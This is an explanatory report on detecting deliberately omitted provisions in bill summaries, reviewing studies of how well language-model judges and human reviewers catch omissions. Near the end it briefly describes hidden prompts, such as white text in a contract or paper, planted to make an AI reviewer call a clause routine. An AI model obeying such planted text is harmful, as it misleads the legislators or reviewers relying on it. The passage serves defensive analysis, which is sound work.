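*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify the lines missing from a document when given both the original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The test used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and wrongly lists few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. An ordinary file-comparison program would have found nearly all the missing lines.

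The models were much better at spotting additions than omissions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. When lines were missing, they scored 30% to 74% on the poems and no more than 40% on the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on relevant words in its input. A missing line leaves no words to draw on. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed a line, which supports this explanation. But a reviewer can't use this fix, because placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

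These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better at comparing two nearly identical documents. A summary is harder to check against its source, because it is meant to omit most of the source and rewords almost everything it keeps. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is worrying because a drafter may need to hide only one or two clauses.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models reviewed answer keys, which list the acceptable answers to a question. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, they detected about 30% of the wrong inclusions and 9% of the omissions, though the figure for omissions was not clearly different from zero. A reviewer can check whether each listed answer belongs, but has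 to think of a missing answer unprompted.

Chen and colleagues also had models write such lists. Models were worse at this than at judging individual answers, but letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost eliminated the difference when a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", defined the right answers. "Could change a reasonable legislator's vote" is not a simple rule.

### Eight ways of asking about missing facts

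The most detailed test of whether models notice omissions in realistic documents comes from medicine. Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A second model, called a judge, may then compare the note with the transcript and flag problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice when a note omits something.

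The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacked a fact from the consultation, such as an allergy, in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. They first considered using doctors' published notes as the answer key, but all 98 that they examined differed materially from their transcripts. Instead, they built lists of facts from the transcripts and used these lists to repair the notes.

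The eight judge designs combined three choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It returned either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once, or eight times with the results combined.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge rated a flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

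In practice, a judge is given one note, without a complete version to compare it with. Of the designs tested on single notes, the one that caught the most omissions flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete notes. The designs that used scores flagged few complete notes but caught fewer than one omission in ten.

Rewording the question didn't solve the problem. The prompt for the researchers' production judge included a line instructing it that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line reduced the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling it to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%. All three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Asking eight times helped only slightly, and an automated search for better prompts produced no gain on new notes. A legislator's aide may therefore get little protection from adding "tell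 me if anything important is missing" when asking a model to compare a summary with a bill.

People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and a similar share of factual errors. The physicians were doing a different task, so the comparison is rough.

### Listing the facts first

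Fox and colleagues did better when they replaced the open question with a series of closed ones. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries, leaving about 38 facts per consultation, and grades those by severity. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The other successful method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check each one. One of the automated searches produced this prompt, but it performed poorly in that search, where the model had to answer without reasoning first. It worked once the researchers let the model work through these steps before answering.

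| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open question with a score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

Both methods still missed most omissions, though they did better on critical ones, catching 39.7% and 58.9% of them.

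The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When a judge had the list but still gave one overall score, its ability to tell the two notes apart rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Averaging the verdicts into a coverage score lost much of this gain. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. On a subset of the notes, a cutoff based on average coverage caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% with the same rate of false alarms. Averaging has the same problem with the longer water-plant bill, where dozens of honest descriptions outweigh two hidden facts.

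Even a low catch rate could deter a drafter if someone checked every summary. In the earlier model with invented numbers, hiding a provision was no longer worth the risk once the chance of getting caught rose above 0.2. If a legislature ran the multi-step check on every bill and it worked as well as it did on these notes, the chance of catching a hidden provision would be about 0.25. That estimate optimistically assumes that drafters don't adapt to the checker. The multi-step check cost $0.45 per note, and the single prompt cost about $0.05. Checking a long bill would cost more, but probably far less than a lawyer's time.

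False alarms would take up staff time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries hide a provision. At the rates in the table, the multi-step method would correctly flag about 25 of them and wrongly flag 24 others, while the single prompt would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 56. The multi-step method also identifies the missing fact, so an aide could look up the clause and quickly dismiss a false alarm.

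Neither method worked well when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared in another, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the treatment plan. The multi-step method flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. This may matter less for a bill, since a summary that mentions a provision anywhere has disclosed it. But a drafter could probably also pass the check by mentioning a provision only in half a sentence near the end.

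When the researchers ran both methods on 261 real notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the multi-step method and 44.2% for the single prompt. The real notes had more gaps than the carefully repaired ones. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with 5.2% false alarms. Summaries of bills leave out far more than clinical notes do, so a checker would have to limit its list to material provisions to avoid flagging almost everything.

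Most of these results come from one GPT-family model. A Gemini model with an ordinary prompt caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so some models are clearly better at this than others. Letting the GPT model reason first improved its detection of both omissions and additions, but the gap between the two did not close.

### Learning which facts matter

A coverage check must decide which facts are important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) inferred this from summaries that doctors had already written. They had a model label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records of 5,000 hospital admissions by whether its content appeared in the doctor's summary, then trained another model to predict these labels. For a new patient, the software ranks the sentences in the record by predicted importance and lists any of the top 100 that an AI-written summary leaves out.

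Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had found them. For the trained system, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 for a system that used a language model to assess importance. The trained system was also cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many important omissions it missed, because that would have required clinicians to read the full records.

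The two clinicians often disagreed about which omissions were meaningful. Of the 250 that the trained system flagged, 141 were meaningful to at least one clinician, but only 71 to both. Legislators from opposing parties would probably agree even less about which provisions are important.

A parliament could train a similar system on old bills and their summaries, but it would have to choose the summaries carefully. A system trained on explanatory memoranda would learn to rank awkward clauses low, because departments usually leave them out of the memoranda. Digests by independent staff would be safer, but the system might still rank a new kind of harmful clause low if it resembled nothing mentioned in earlier digests.

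### Changing one fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, found a way to test for an omission without asking a model whether anything is missing. The inputs are the source, the summary and one fact that someone has chosen to check. The software replaces the fact with a plausible alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", and leaves the rest of the source alone. It then measures how much less likely a language model finds the same summary:

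change = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives the summary's tokens (words or parts of words). Changing a fact in the source should make the summary less likely if the summary states that fact, but should barely affect the summary's probability if it omits the fact.

In the water-plant bill, a reviewer could change the definition in clause 7 from "any period that the agency declares" to "any period of flood or drought". The statement that clause 7 "defines terms" fits both versions equally well, so the software would report a probable omission.

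Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. When they averaged up to three replacements for each fact, the method rated a summary without the fact as more suspicious than one with it 76% to 83% of the time across four models. The best other method they tried reached 64%, and guessing would give 50%.

Some of this success came from shared wording. When the researchers used one replacement and subtracted the effect of merely rephrasing the fact, the figure fell to between 59% and 62%. The method might therefore struggle with a plain-language summary that shares few words with the statute. It also can only test a fact that someone already suspects is missing.

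### Comparing what readers would believe

Another approach compares the impressions that two texts would give a reader. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open an article. A model describes what a reader would conclude from the preview, then from the full article. If the two conclusions differ substantially, the model labels the preview misleading and explains what is missing.

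The researchers used this procedure to label 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, and kept only those on which two models agreed. Human annotators agreed with more than 94% of the labels. Discarding disputed cases made the labels more reliable but the test easier than judging previews in practice.

When Li and colleagues asked other models to spot the misleading previews, a small model caught 42% and a much larger one from the same family caught 76%. After training on the two impressions and the explanations, the small model caught 88%, but it also wrongly flagged 16% of the other previews, compared with 4% for the larger model.

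This resembles how the Utah court judged Amendment D, by considering what the whole ballot title would lead a reasonable voter to believe. A model could describe what a voter would expect from "strengthen the initiative process", describe what the amendment would do, and compare the two. This could catch a misleading phrase that a support check would allow. The method should suit short ballot measures better than long bills, because a model that condenses 1,000 pages into an overall impression may itself leave out the harmful clause.

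### Evidence from legal texts

These results come from clinical notes, hospital records, meetings and news, so they only suggest how well software would find a hidden clause in a bill. There is less evidence from legal texts, and none of it comes from summaries whose authors wanted to hide something.

Elaraby and Litman had eight fairly small models summarize 1,049 Canadian court opinions, which averaged about 4,400 words. The best model covered 73% of the important content. Depending on the model, summaries left out between 28% and 47% of the important facts but got only 3% to 6% of them wrong. Most of the problems were therefore omissions, which a support check would not have revealed. GPT-5-mini covered 74% in the later tests by Elaraby and colleagues.

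The software's coverage scores correlated only moderately with legal experts' ratings, at about 0.6. The two experts also agreed only moderately with each other, so no set of scores could have matched both perfectly.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes tests in which models summarize 3,269 federal bills and 1,237 from California. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades each summary on completeness and other criteria by comparing it with a reference summary. If the reference leaves out a harmful clause, a model that also leaves it out could still get full marks.

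Two other projects tested models as reviewers of legal documents. In one case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a model accepted a summary that gave the right outcome of a Korean judgment but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), researchers removed important wording from contracts, but each removal put one section in conflict with another. A reviewer can find that conflict in the remaining text, whereas a summary that omits a clause may contain no contradiction.

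Models do better when a reviewer asks whether a contract contains a particular kind of clause. In *ContractEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered that there was no related clause about 1% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 7%, and one small model more than 30%. A legislator worried about appeals could therefore skip the summary and have a model search the bill for any clause that limits them, which might well turn up clause 11.

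## Checking a summary whose author wants to deceive

The omissions in the software tests were either accidents or deliberate deletions by researchers. A drafter who wants to deceive legislators can choose what to hide, where to mention it and how to word the clause. A check that works fairly well on ordinary mistakes may do much worse on that drafter's summary.

### When the drafter chooses the omission

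A catch rate averages over several kinds of omission. In the clinical-note tests by Fox and colleagues, the single prompt for listing facts and then checking them flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, but the rate varied widely with how much of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note.

| What was left of the missing fact | Notes | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 53.3% |
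| A fragment | 86 | 27.9% |
| A full restatement in another place | 57 | 7.0% |

The same prompt wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes, so it barely distinguished them from the last group. The 36.9% average depends on the mix of omissions the researchers built. If a drafter's omissions all resembled the last group, the catch rate would be about 7%. A passing mention in a bill's summary could make an omission just as hard to catch.

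The importance grades are another weak point. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same facts without written criteria, they agreed only slightly more than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.66 with written criteria, but that test also used a different pair of models and more facts.

These grades matter a great deal because the multi-step check flags a note only if a fact graded critical is missing. Including the next grade down would have raised its catch rate from 24.6% to 59.0%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 2.7% to 35.7%. So a harmful provision graded one level too low will often get through. Software that learns its grades from old summaries is especially likely to underrate an unusual harm.

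An effect spread over several clauses may get no grade, because no single clause contains it. Part of it may even be in a different law. If a bill deletes the word "written" from an existing definition of "written consent", it changes every provision that uses the definition, but a list of the bill's own provisions will show only that one word was deleted.

A drafter who can run the checker can find out whether a summary passes before anyone else sees it. The lobbyist model in the test by Dogra and colleagues had a similar advantage because it used the critic's objections to rewrite its amendments.

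### Comparing the law before and after

One defence is to ignore the summary at first and compare the current law with the law as it would stand if the bill passed. This keeps the drafter's description from influencing the result.

The US House has long required something like this through its "Ramseyer rule", which makes committee reports show the changes a bill makes to existing law, with repealed words struck through and new words in italics. A later rule called for, by December 31, 2017, a searchable electronic version for bills that reach the floor, as Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI* explains. The House Clerk's office demonstrated the completed software in June 2026, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026).

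The software shows how a bill would change current law and how two versions of a bill differ. All House staff can use the tool that compares versions. Staff must take an online course to use the tool that shows changes to current law, and more than 400 have access to it, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). The public can't use the software, though the Congressional Data Coalition has asked for public access.

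This sort of comparison is hard because Congress often moves text around and bundles bills together. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021) gives the example of a Colorado wilderness bill that the House combined with five others. Microsoft Word showed the old bill as entirely deleted and the whole package as new, while the House software identified the text that remained. But when the House deleted three paragraphs from a long list of similar ones and renumbered the rest, readers using the 2021 version of the software could not easily tell which three were gone.

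A comparison with current law would have shown that the 1999 copyright amendment added the words "as a sound recording" to the list of works made for hire, whatever heading was above them. A reader would still have needed to know what the list did, but a musicians' union could have told them.

It would be much less useful for the water-plant bill, which creates a new licensing system. Nearly all of the text would appear as an addition, so clauses 7 and 11 wouldn't stand out. The Office of the Clerk warns that such free-standing provisions are as important as amendments to current law, and that comparisons alone aren't enough to fully understand a bill. The software therefore includes a viewer for reading the whole bill, and the 2021 version could list every term the bill defined. For the water-plant bill, that list would include "emergency period", which would lead a curious reader to clause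 7.

The Congressional Research Service has a separate program that finds similar text in other bills, including passages within longer bills. It covers bills from the Congress that began in 2013 onward. If a provision failed as its own bill and later appeared on page 500 of a budget bill, the program might find it even if the budget bill's summary omitted it.

### Asking what the bill does

To find an effect that no single clause contains, a reviewer can use a fixed set of questions about the bill's effects. The reviewer, or a model that has seen only the bill, answers them from the text, and the reviewer then compares the answers with the summary. For the water-plant bill, the results might look like this.

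| Question | Answer from the bill | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains discretion? | The agency, which can declare an emergency period without any particular reason | 7 |
| Which official decisions can nobody appeal? | Licenses that the agency grants during an emergency period | 11 |
| Who decides when that exception applies? | The agency | 7, 11 |
| How long can the exception last? | As long as the agency keeps extending the emergency | 7, 11 |
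| Who loses a right? | Owners of existing plants, who will need a license after a year | 1, 12 |

The agency's summary answers none of the first four questions. A legislator would now have four specific things to ask the agency about.

The third question matters most. A hurried reviewer might stop at the second because its answer sounds reasonable. To answer the third, the reviewer has to look up "emergency period" and substitute its definition for the term in clause 11.

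The wording of the last question leaves out the neighbors because their right to appeal is new. Clause 10 creates it and clause 11 lets the agency suspend it, so they lose nothing compared with current law. Asking which decisions nobody can appeal avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on current law.

Other bills would need different questions. Asking "Who will pay more?" should reveal that a luxury tax covers heating oil, and asking "What can no longer be published?" should reveal that a privacy clause hides surgeons' death rates. Asking "Which court orders become harder to enforce?" would have led to the contempt section that Mike Flood missed. A list of one or two dozen questions could probably cover most familiar harms, but it could still miss an unfamiliar one.

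The questions will also turn up a lot of harmless material. Most regulatory bills give officials some discretion, and a budget bill of 1,100 pages might do so hundreds of times. Reviewers could start with the answers the summary leaves out, especially where the official who gains a power also decides when it applies.

A legislator can ask the drafter the same questions. The agency could defend "makes related changes to appeals" as true, but it would find it harder to defend a written statement that every license can be appealed.

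### Keeping some questions from the drafter

Publishing the questions would let honest drafters answer them in their summaries, and legislators would notice if an expected answer was missing. But a drafter who knows every question can write a bill and summary that produce reassuring answers to all of them.

A legislature could publish a core set of questions and keep a larger set private. Suppose it has 50 private questions, and its staff have time to review the answers to ten of them, chosen at random for each bill so that the drafter can't predict them. If five of the 50 would expose a particular hidden provision, the chance of asking at least one of those five is about 69%. The chance of catching the provision would be lower, because the person or model answering a question may get it wrong.

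Private questions have drawbacks. A drafter learns a question whenever it exposes something, so a department that writes dozens of bills a year would gradually learn most of them. Ministers might also fairly object to a secret test of their legislation. The legislature could reduce both problems by publishing each bill's questions after the vote and regularly replacing them. The test would only decide which passages staff read closely, so a minister could still defend those passages in public.

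### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good checker will mostly raise false alarms if few summaries hide anything. Suppose that 2% of summaries conceal a harmful provision and a checker performs as well as the single prompt did on clinical notes, catching 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagging 6.2% of complete notes. The share of flags that are real is then:

(0.02 × 0.369) / (0.02 × 0.369 + 0.98 × 0.062) ≈ 0.11

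Of 1,000 summaries, 20 would conceal something. The checker would flag about seven of those and 61 of the others, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. The multi-step method flags 24.6% of summaries that conceal something and 2.7% of those that don't, so about 16% of its flags would be correct.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a summary is honest. The checker would clear about 932 summaries, 13 of which would still hide a provision, so passing would lower the chance that a summary hides one only from 2% to 1.4%.

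All these rates come from clinical notes, and the 2% is an assumption. Rates for bills could be very different. When Fox and colleagues ran the single prompt on real notes from commercial products without adjusting its threshold, it flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission but also 44.2% of those with no confirmed problem. At those rates, only about 4% of flags would point to a real omission.

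The calculation also assumes that drafters don't adapt. If all their omissions were of the kind the prompt caught only 7% of the time, about 2% of the flags would be real, the same share as if staff had picked summaries at random.

Whether an 11% success rate is acceptable depends on how long it takes to check each flag. If a flag is only a low score, someone may have to reread the whole bill. At five hours a bill, 68 flags would take 340 hours. If each flag includes the relevant clause and a description of what the summary leaves out, a staffer might need ten minutes, and all 68 would take about 11 hours. That seems like little time to spend finding seven concealed provisions.

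The multi-step method already identifies the missing fact and quotes the transcript words that establish it. On the real notes, it flagged 45 of the 87 that had a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those it identified the same omission as the researchers' review panel. Fox and colleagues matched the method's findings to the panel's by shared wording, so the 34 is approximate. In the other flagged notes, a doctor who looked only at the flagged fact might have missed the confirmed omission.

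### How well people catch planted flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in deliberately misleading summaries. Writers summarized one aspect of a short story, news article or similar text. Each wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded the flaw. Other people then listed every problem they could find. Half of them also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model.

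People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it, each with a standard error of about five points. At least some of the extra criticisms were valid, because the writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of criticisms to be valid among those made with help (71%) as among those made without it (73%).

This is the closest of the human tests to catching a deceptive drafter, because the summaries were written to mislead. The models were far weaker than today's, so current ones might help more. But participants missed the intended flaw more than half the time with the models' help, even though they had been told to look for problems and the texts were only about 1,500 to 3,000 words long.

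Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could sometimes recognize a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw. A reviewer who gets only a score from such a model cannot easily find out what is wrong.

People may do worse when nobody has told them to look for mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025), whose study Fox and colleagues cite for comparison, asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and that the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Only one doctor fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed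 reply unedited.

One draft attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug and did not mention signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five of the doctors caught this, although all of them had the training to do so. A legislator reading about an unfamiliar licensing system would have less knowledge to draw on.

In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, legislators could become even less vigilant, because more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, whereas a legislator might read 50 honest summaries for every deceptive one.

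Software that checks summaries could create the same overconfidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

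A "no omissions found" message could mislead an experienced legislative aide in the same way. It would be safer for the software to list the provisions it checked and the passages it found for each, without marking the summary as passed.

### Tests on legal documents

*Better Call CLAUSE* is the nearest legal equivalent of these tests, although it involves neither summaries nor human reviewers. It planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts and asked four models, all now old, whether each contract contained a discrepancy. For one set of contracts with missing wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes almost every time. It flagged 96% of the flawed contracts, but only about half of the contracts it flagged were flawed, and its overall accuracy was about 50%.

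There appears to be no published test of whether reviewers can find a harmful provision in a bill when the summary was written to conceal it. Such a test would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could take a few hundred old bills, add a harmful provision to some, and pay experienced drafters to write the summaries. The drafters would earn a bonus whenever reviewers missed a provision. They would also write honest summaries of unaltered bills so the researchers could count false alarms.

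Former legislative staff could serve as reviewers. Some would get only the summary, some would also get the bill, and others would get both plus a checker or a list of effect questions. The researchers would record whether each reviewer found the provision, how long it took and whether it changed their vote. Half of the drafters should be allowed to try the checker first. Comparing their success with the others' would show how much keeping the questions private helps.

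If the checker helped as much as the criticisms did in the OpenAI experiment, which raised the catch rate from 27% to 45%, the researchers would need about 110 concealed provisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If only 2% of summaries concealed anything, as in the earlier example, each group would have to review about 5,500 summaries. The main experiment would therefore have to use an unrealistically high share of deceptive summaries. A smaller experiment could test whether reviewers stay attentive by giving a few of them a long run of honest summaries before the first deceptive one.

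## Summaries written by someone other than the drafter

Reviewers can avoid some of this investigation by getting a second summary from someone other than the drafter. Someone who summarizes the water-plant bill without having seen the agency's summary may mention clause 11 simply because it looks important, even if nobody suspects the agency.

An outside summarizer needs the full bill rather than a department's briefing, time to read it before the vote, and enough legal knowledge to notice, for example, that a definition in clause 7 changes what clause 11 does. The summarizer should also have no stake in the result, though this matters more for making the summary credible than for finding harmful provisions. Opponents have the strongest motive to search a bill for faults, but congressional staffers trust them less than they trust supporters.

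Finally, the drafter must not be able to take away the job of writing the summary. Utah's nonpartisan attorneys may have met every other condition, but the legislature whose amendments they described gave the job to its own leaders. Australia's arrangement looks more secure because the head of the Parliamentary Library holds an independent statutory office. A minister who dislikes a digest can't assign the next one to the department, although a parliamentary majority could still change the statute or restrict the library's budget. In the United States, the law governing the Congressional Research Service (CRS) guarantees its research independence, as the Committee on House Administration's chairman noted in June 2026.

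### Parliamentary research services

Time is often the hardest condition to meet. The Australian Parliamentary Library tries to publish each Bills Digest before the first chamber debates the bill. If it can't, its 2012 policy sets a deadline of 24 hours before the debate in the second chamber. The Parliamentary Library's performance report for 2017–18 gives these figures:

| Year | Digests published | Too late for the first chamber's debate | Government bills with no digest |
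|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 117 | 43 (37%) | – |
| 2016–17 | 121 | 30 (25%) | 26 |
| 2017–18 | 133 | 42 (32%) | 24 |

A late digest can still help the second chamber, and legislators can normally get a draft once a second reader has approved it. Of the 24 bills without a digest in 2017–18, one passed both houses on the day the government introduced it, too quickly for anyone to write a careful digest. Two were replaced by new bills that did get digests, and nine were discussed on the library's blog. The library gave no reason why the other 12 had no digest.

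For 2024–25, the Parliamentary Library lists 52 digests, five of them marked as preliminary. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists 86 bills introduced that year, totaling 4,577 pages. Dividing 52 by 86 would understate the library's coverage, because several digests deal with more than one bill.

The Parliamentary Library sometimes has to work very fast. On January 12, 2026, the prime minister announced that Parliament would return early to consider a bill on antisemitism, extremism and guns. The government released a draft the next day, and the library wrote a preliminary digest of it, titled *Exposure Draft legislation* (2026). Such a digest gives legislators something to read, but the government may change the draft before introducing the bill.

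The library tries to limit how much its authors borrow from the government's explanation. Its 2012 policy encourages them to postpone reading the explanatory memorandum. It also tells them not to copy substantial sections of the memorandum and to explain the bill in their own words where possible. But the authors may ask government agencies for advice, so a department can still influence the digest.

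The Parliamentary Library's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) shows what a digest can add. It reports overwhelming criticism that the bill could undermine transparency, and lists a Senate committee's concerns about weak review rights and the broad delegation of administrative power. The water agency hid provisions of this sort. However, the digest's author could draw on a committee and many critics who had already read the bill. Someone writing a digest of a dull licensing bill might have only the text.

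The *Editorial policy* of Britain's House of Commons Library sets a similar goal of publishing briefings on all major government bills in time for the second reading, the first full debate. The authors and the library's director of research decide what to include or omit. The policy does not specify whether authors should read the government's explanatory notes before or after the bill. The library also produces papers after the committee stage, according to the UK Parliament's *Briefing papers* page, so a second briefing could cover a clause the government added in committee.

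These are aims, and there seems to be no British count of late briefings like Australia's. The House of Commons Library's *Research Briefing* page, for example, dates its briefing on the Social Housing Bill September 7, 2026, three days before the second reading. Members may have had the briefing for longer, since the library changes the date whenever it significantly revises one. The word "major" is a bigger problem, because a drafter would do best to hide a clause in a bill that nobody considers major.

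The backlog at CRS is less serious than it sounds. FedScoop reported that the service's director, Karen Donfried, said CRS mostly needs help summarizing bills that don't reach the floor. Legislators rarely need a warning about those bills, unless someone later moves the text into a larger bill.

Short deadlines are harder to manage. Donfried told the committee that if a congressional staffer wants a fully cited memo sooner than analysts can write it, they may call to ask what the member urgently needs to know. That is sensible, but a staffer who has never heard of clause 11 won't ask about it. Summaries can also miss late changes. Negotiators added the 1999 copyright amendment near the end of the process, so even a perfect summary of an earlier version would have left it out.

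### Oregon's citizen panels

Oregon tried having ordinary voters write the summary. After an experiment in 2010, the state set up a commission to run the Citizens' Initiative Review. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, the commission convened 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens every even-numbered year to study a ballot measure for three to five days. They heard from expert witnesses, met in small groups and weighed the two sides' claims. Then they wrote a Citizens' Statement, which the secretary of state printed in the official pamphlet for every registered voter.

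A panel of 24 people meeting for five days spends 120 person-days on one measure, far more attention than most voters give a measure.

The statements seem to inform people who read them. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* describes an online experiment in which reading a statement changed what voters knew, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A phone survey found a similar link between using the statement and voting choices, though some results were mixed. The survey is weaker evidence because people who choose to read a statement may differ from those who don't.

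Gastil et al. (2023) pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews, held from 2010 to 2018. They tested 10,872 registered voters on 82 factual claims, with each voter answering about six on average. Reading the statement improved voters' knowledge, especially among those with more faith in this kind of deliberation. They found little sign that readers accepted only the facts that suited their side.

None of this shows how often a panel finds a provision that the sponsor tried to hide. Panelists have time to read the whole measure, but they probably depend on witnesses to explain it, and a witness who has relied on the sponsor's summary won't know about a hidden clause. The experiments also showed people the statement, whereas many voters never open the pamphlet. Another objection is that panels give two dozen unelected people influence over everyone else's vote.

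Reviewing only a few measures weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example, hiding a provision stopped being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passed 0.2. If a panel would find 80% of hidden provisions in the measures it reviews, but reviews only one measure in four, chosen at random, the chance is exactly 0.2. If sponsors know in advance which measure the panel will review, the panel doesn't deter them from hiding provisions in the other three.

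### AI summarizers that the reviewer chooses

Legislators can use a language model to summarize every bill, including those for which they can't convene a panel. Staff in both chambers of Congress already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, according to FedScoop. A model can summarize a long bill in minutes and write a line about each of its 200 provisions, far more than fit in a 250-word CRS abstract. The night before a vote, an aide can ask it follow-up questions, such as which decisions nobody can appeal. This would help most when the library's digest arrives after the debate.

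The reviewer can write the model's instructions, but the bill comes from the drafter, who might hide other instructions in it. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) cites a report of research papers that contained hidden prompts to influence AI peer reviewers. A company could try the same in a contract file, using white text on a white background to instruct the model to call the renewal clause routine. A reviewer should be able to see the hidden text by converting the file to plain text and reading the result.

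Blind spots are harder to detect when the reviewer's model shares them with the drafter's. A second model helps only if it catches things the first missed.

Suppose that two summarizers each miss 40% of concealed provisions. The chance that both miss the same one is:

0.4² + *r* × 0.4 × 0.6

Here *r* is the correlation between the two summarizers' misses. It is 0 if one summarizer missing a provision doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and 1 if they always miss the same provisions.

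| Correlation (*r*) | Provisions both miss | Share of the first summarizer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for hidden clauses, but researchers have studied how models' mistakes overlap on questions with known answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a range of models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

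That 87% describes which mistake the models made once they had failed, so it doesn't measure *r*, which depends on whether they fail on the same questions. A better clue to *r* is that all the models failed together on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If 15 models were each wrong half the time and their errors were independent, all 15 would fail together only about once in 33,000 questions. The real models' failures clearly cluster, probably in part because some questions are hard for everyone, as a well-hidden clause would be.

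A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal exam questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one model was right. Nobody can tell which model to believe on an exam without the answer key, but a reviewer looking for hidden provisions can check each model's claims against the bill. If only one of 15 summaries mentions that the agency can suspend appeals, an aide can open clause 11 and see that it's true. The reviewer should therefore check everything that any of the models finds, rather than take a vote.

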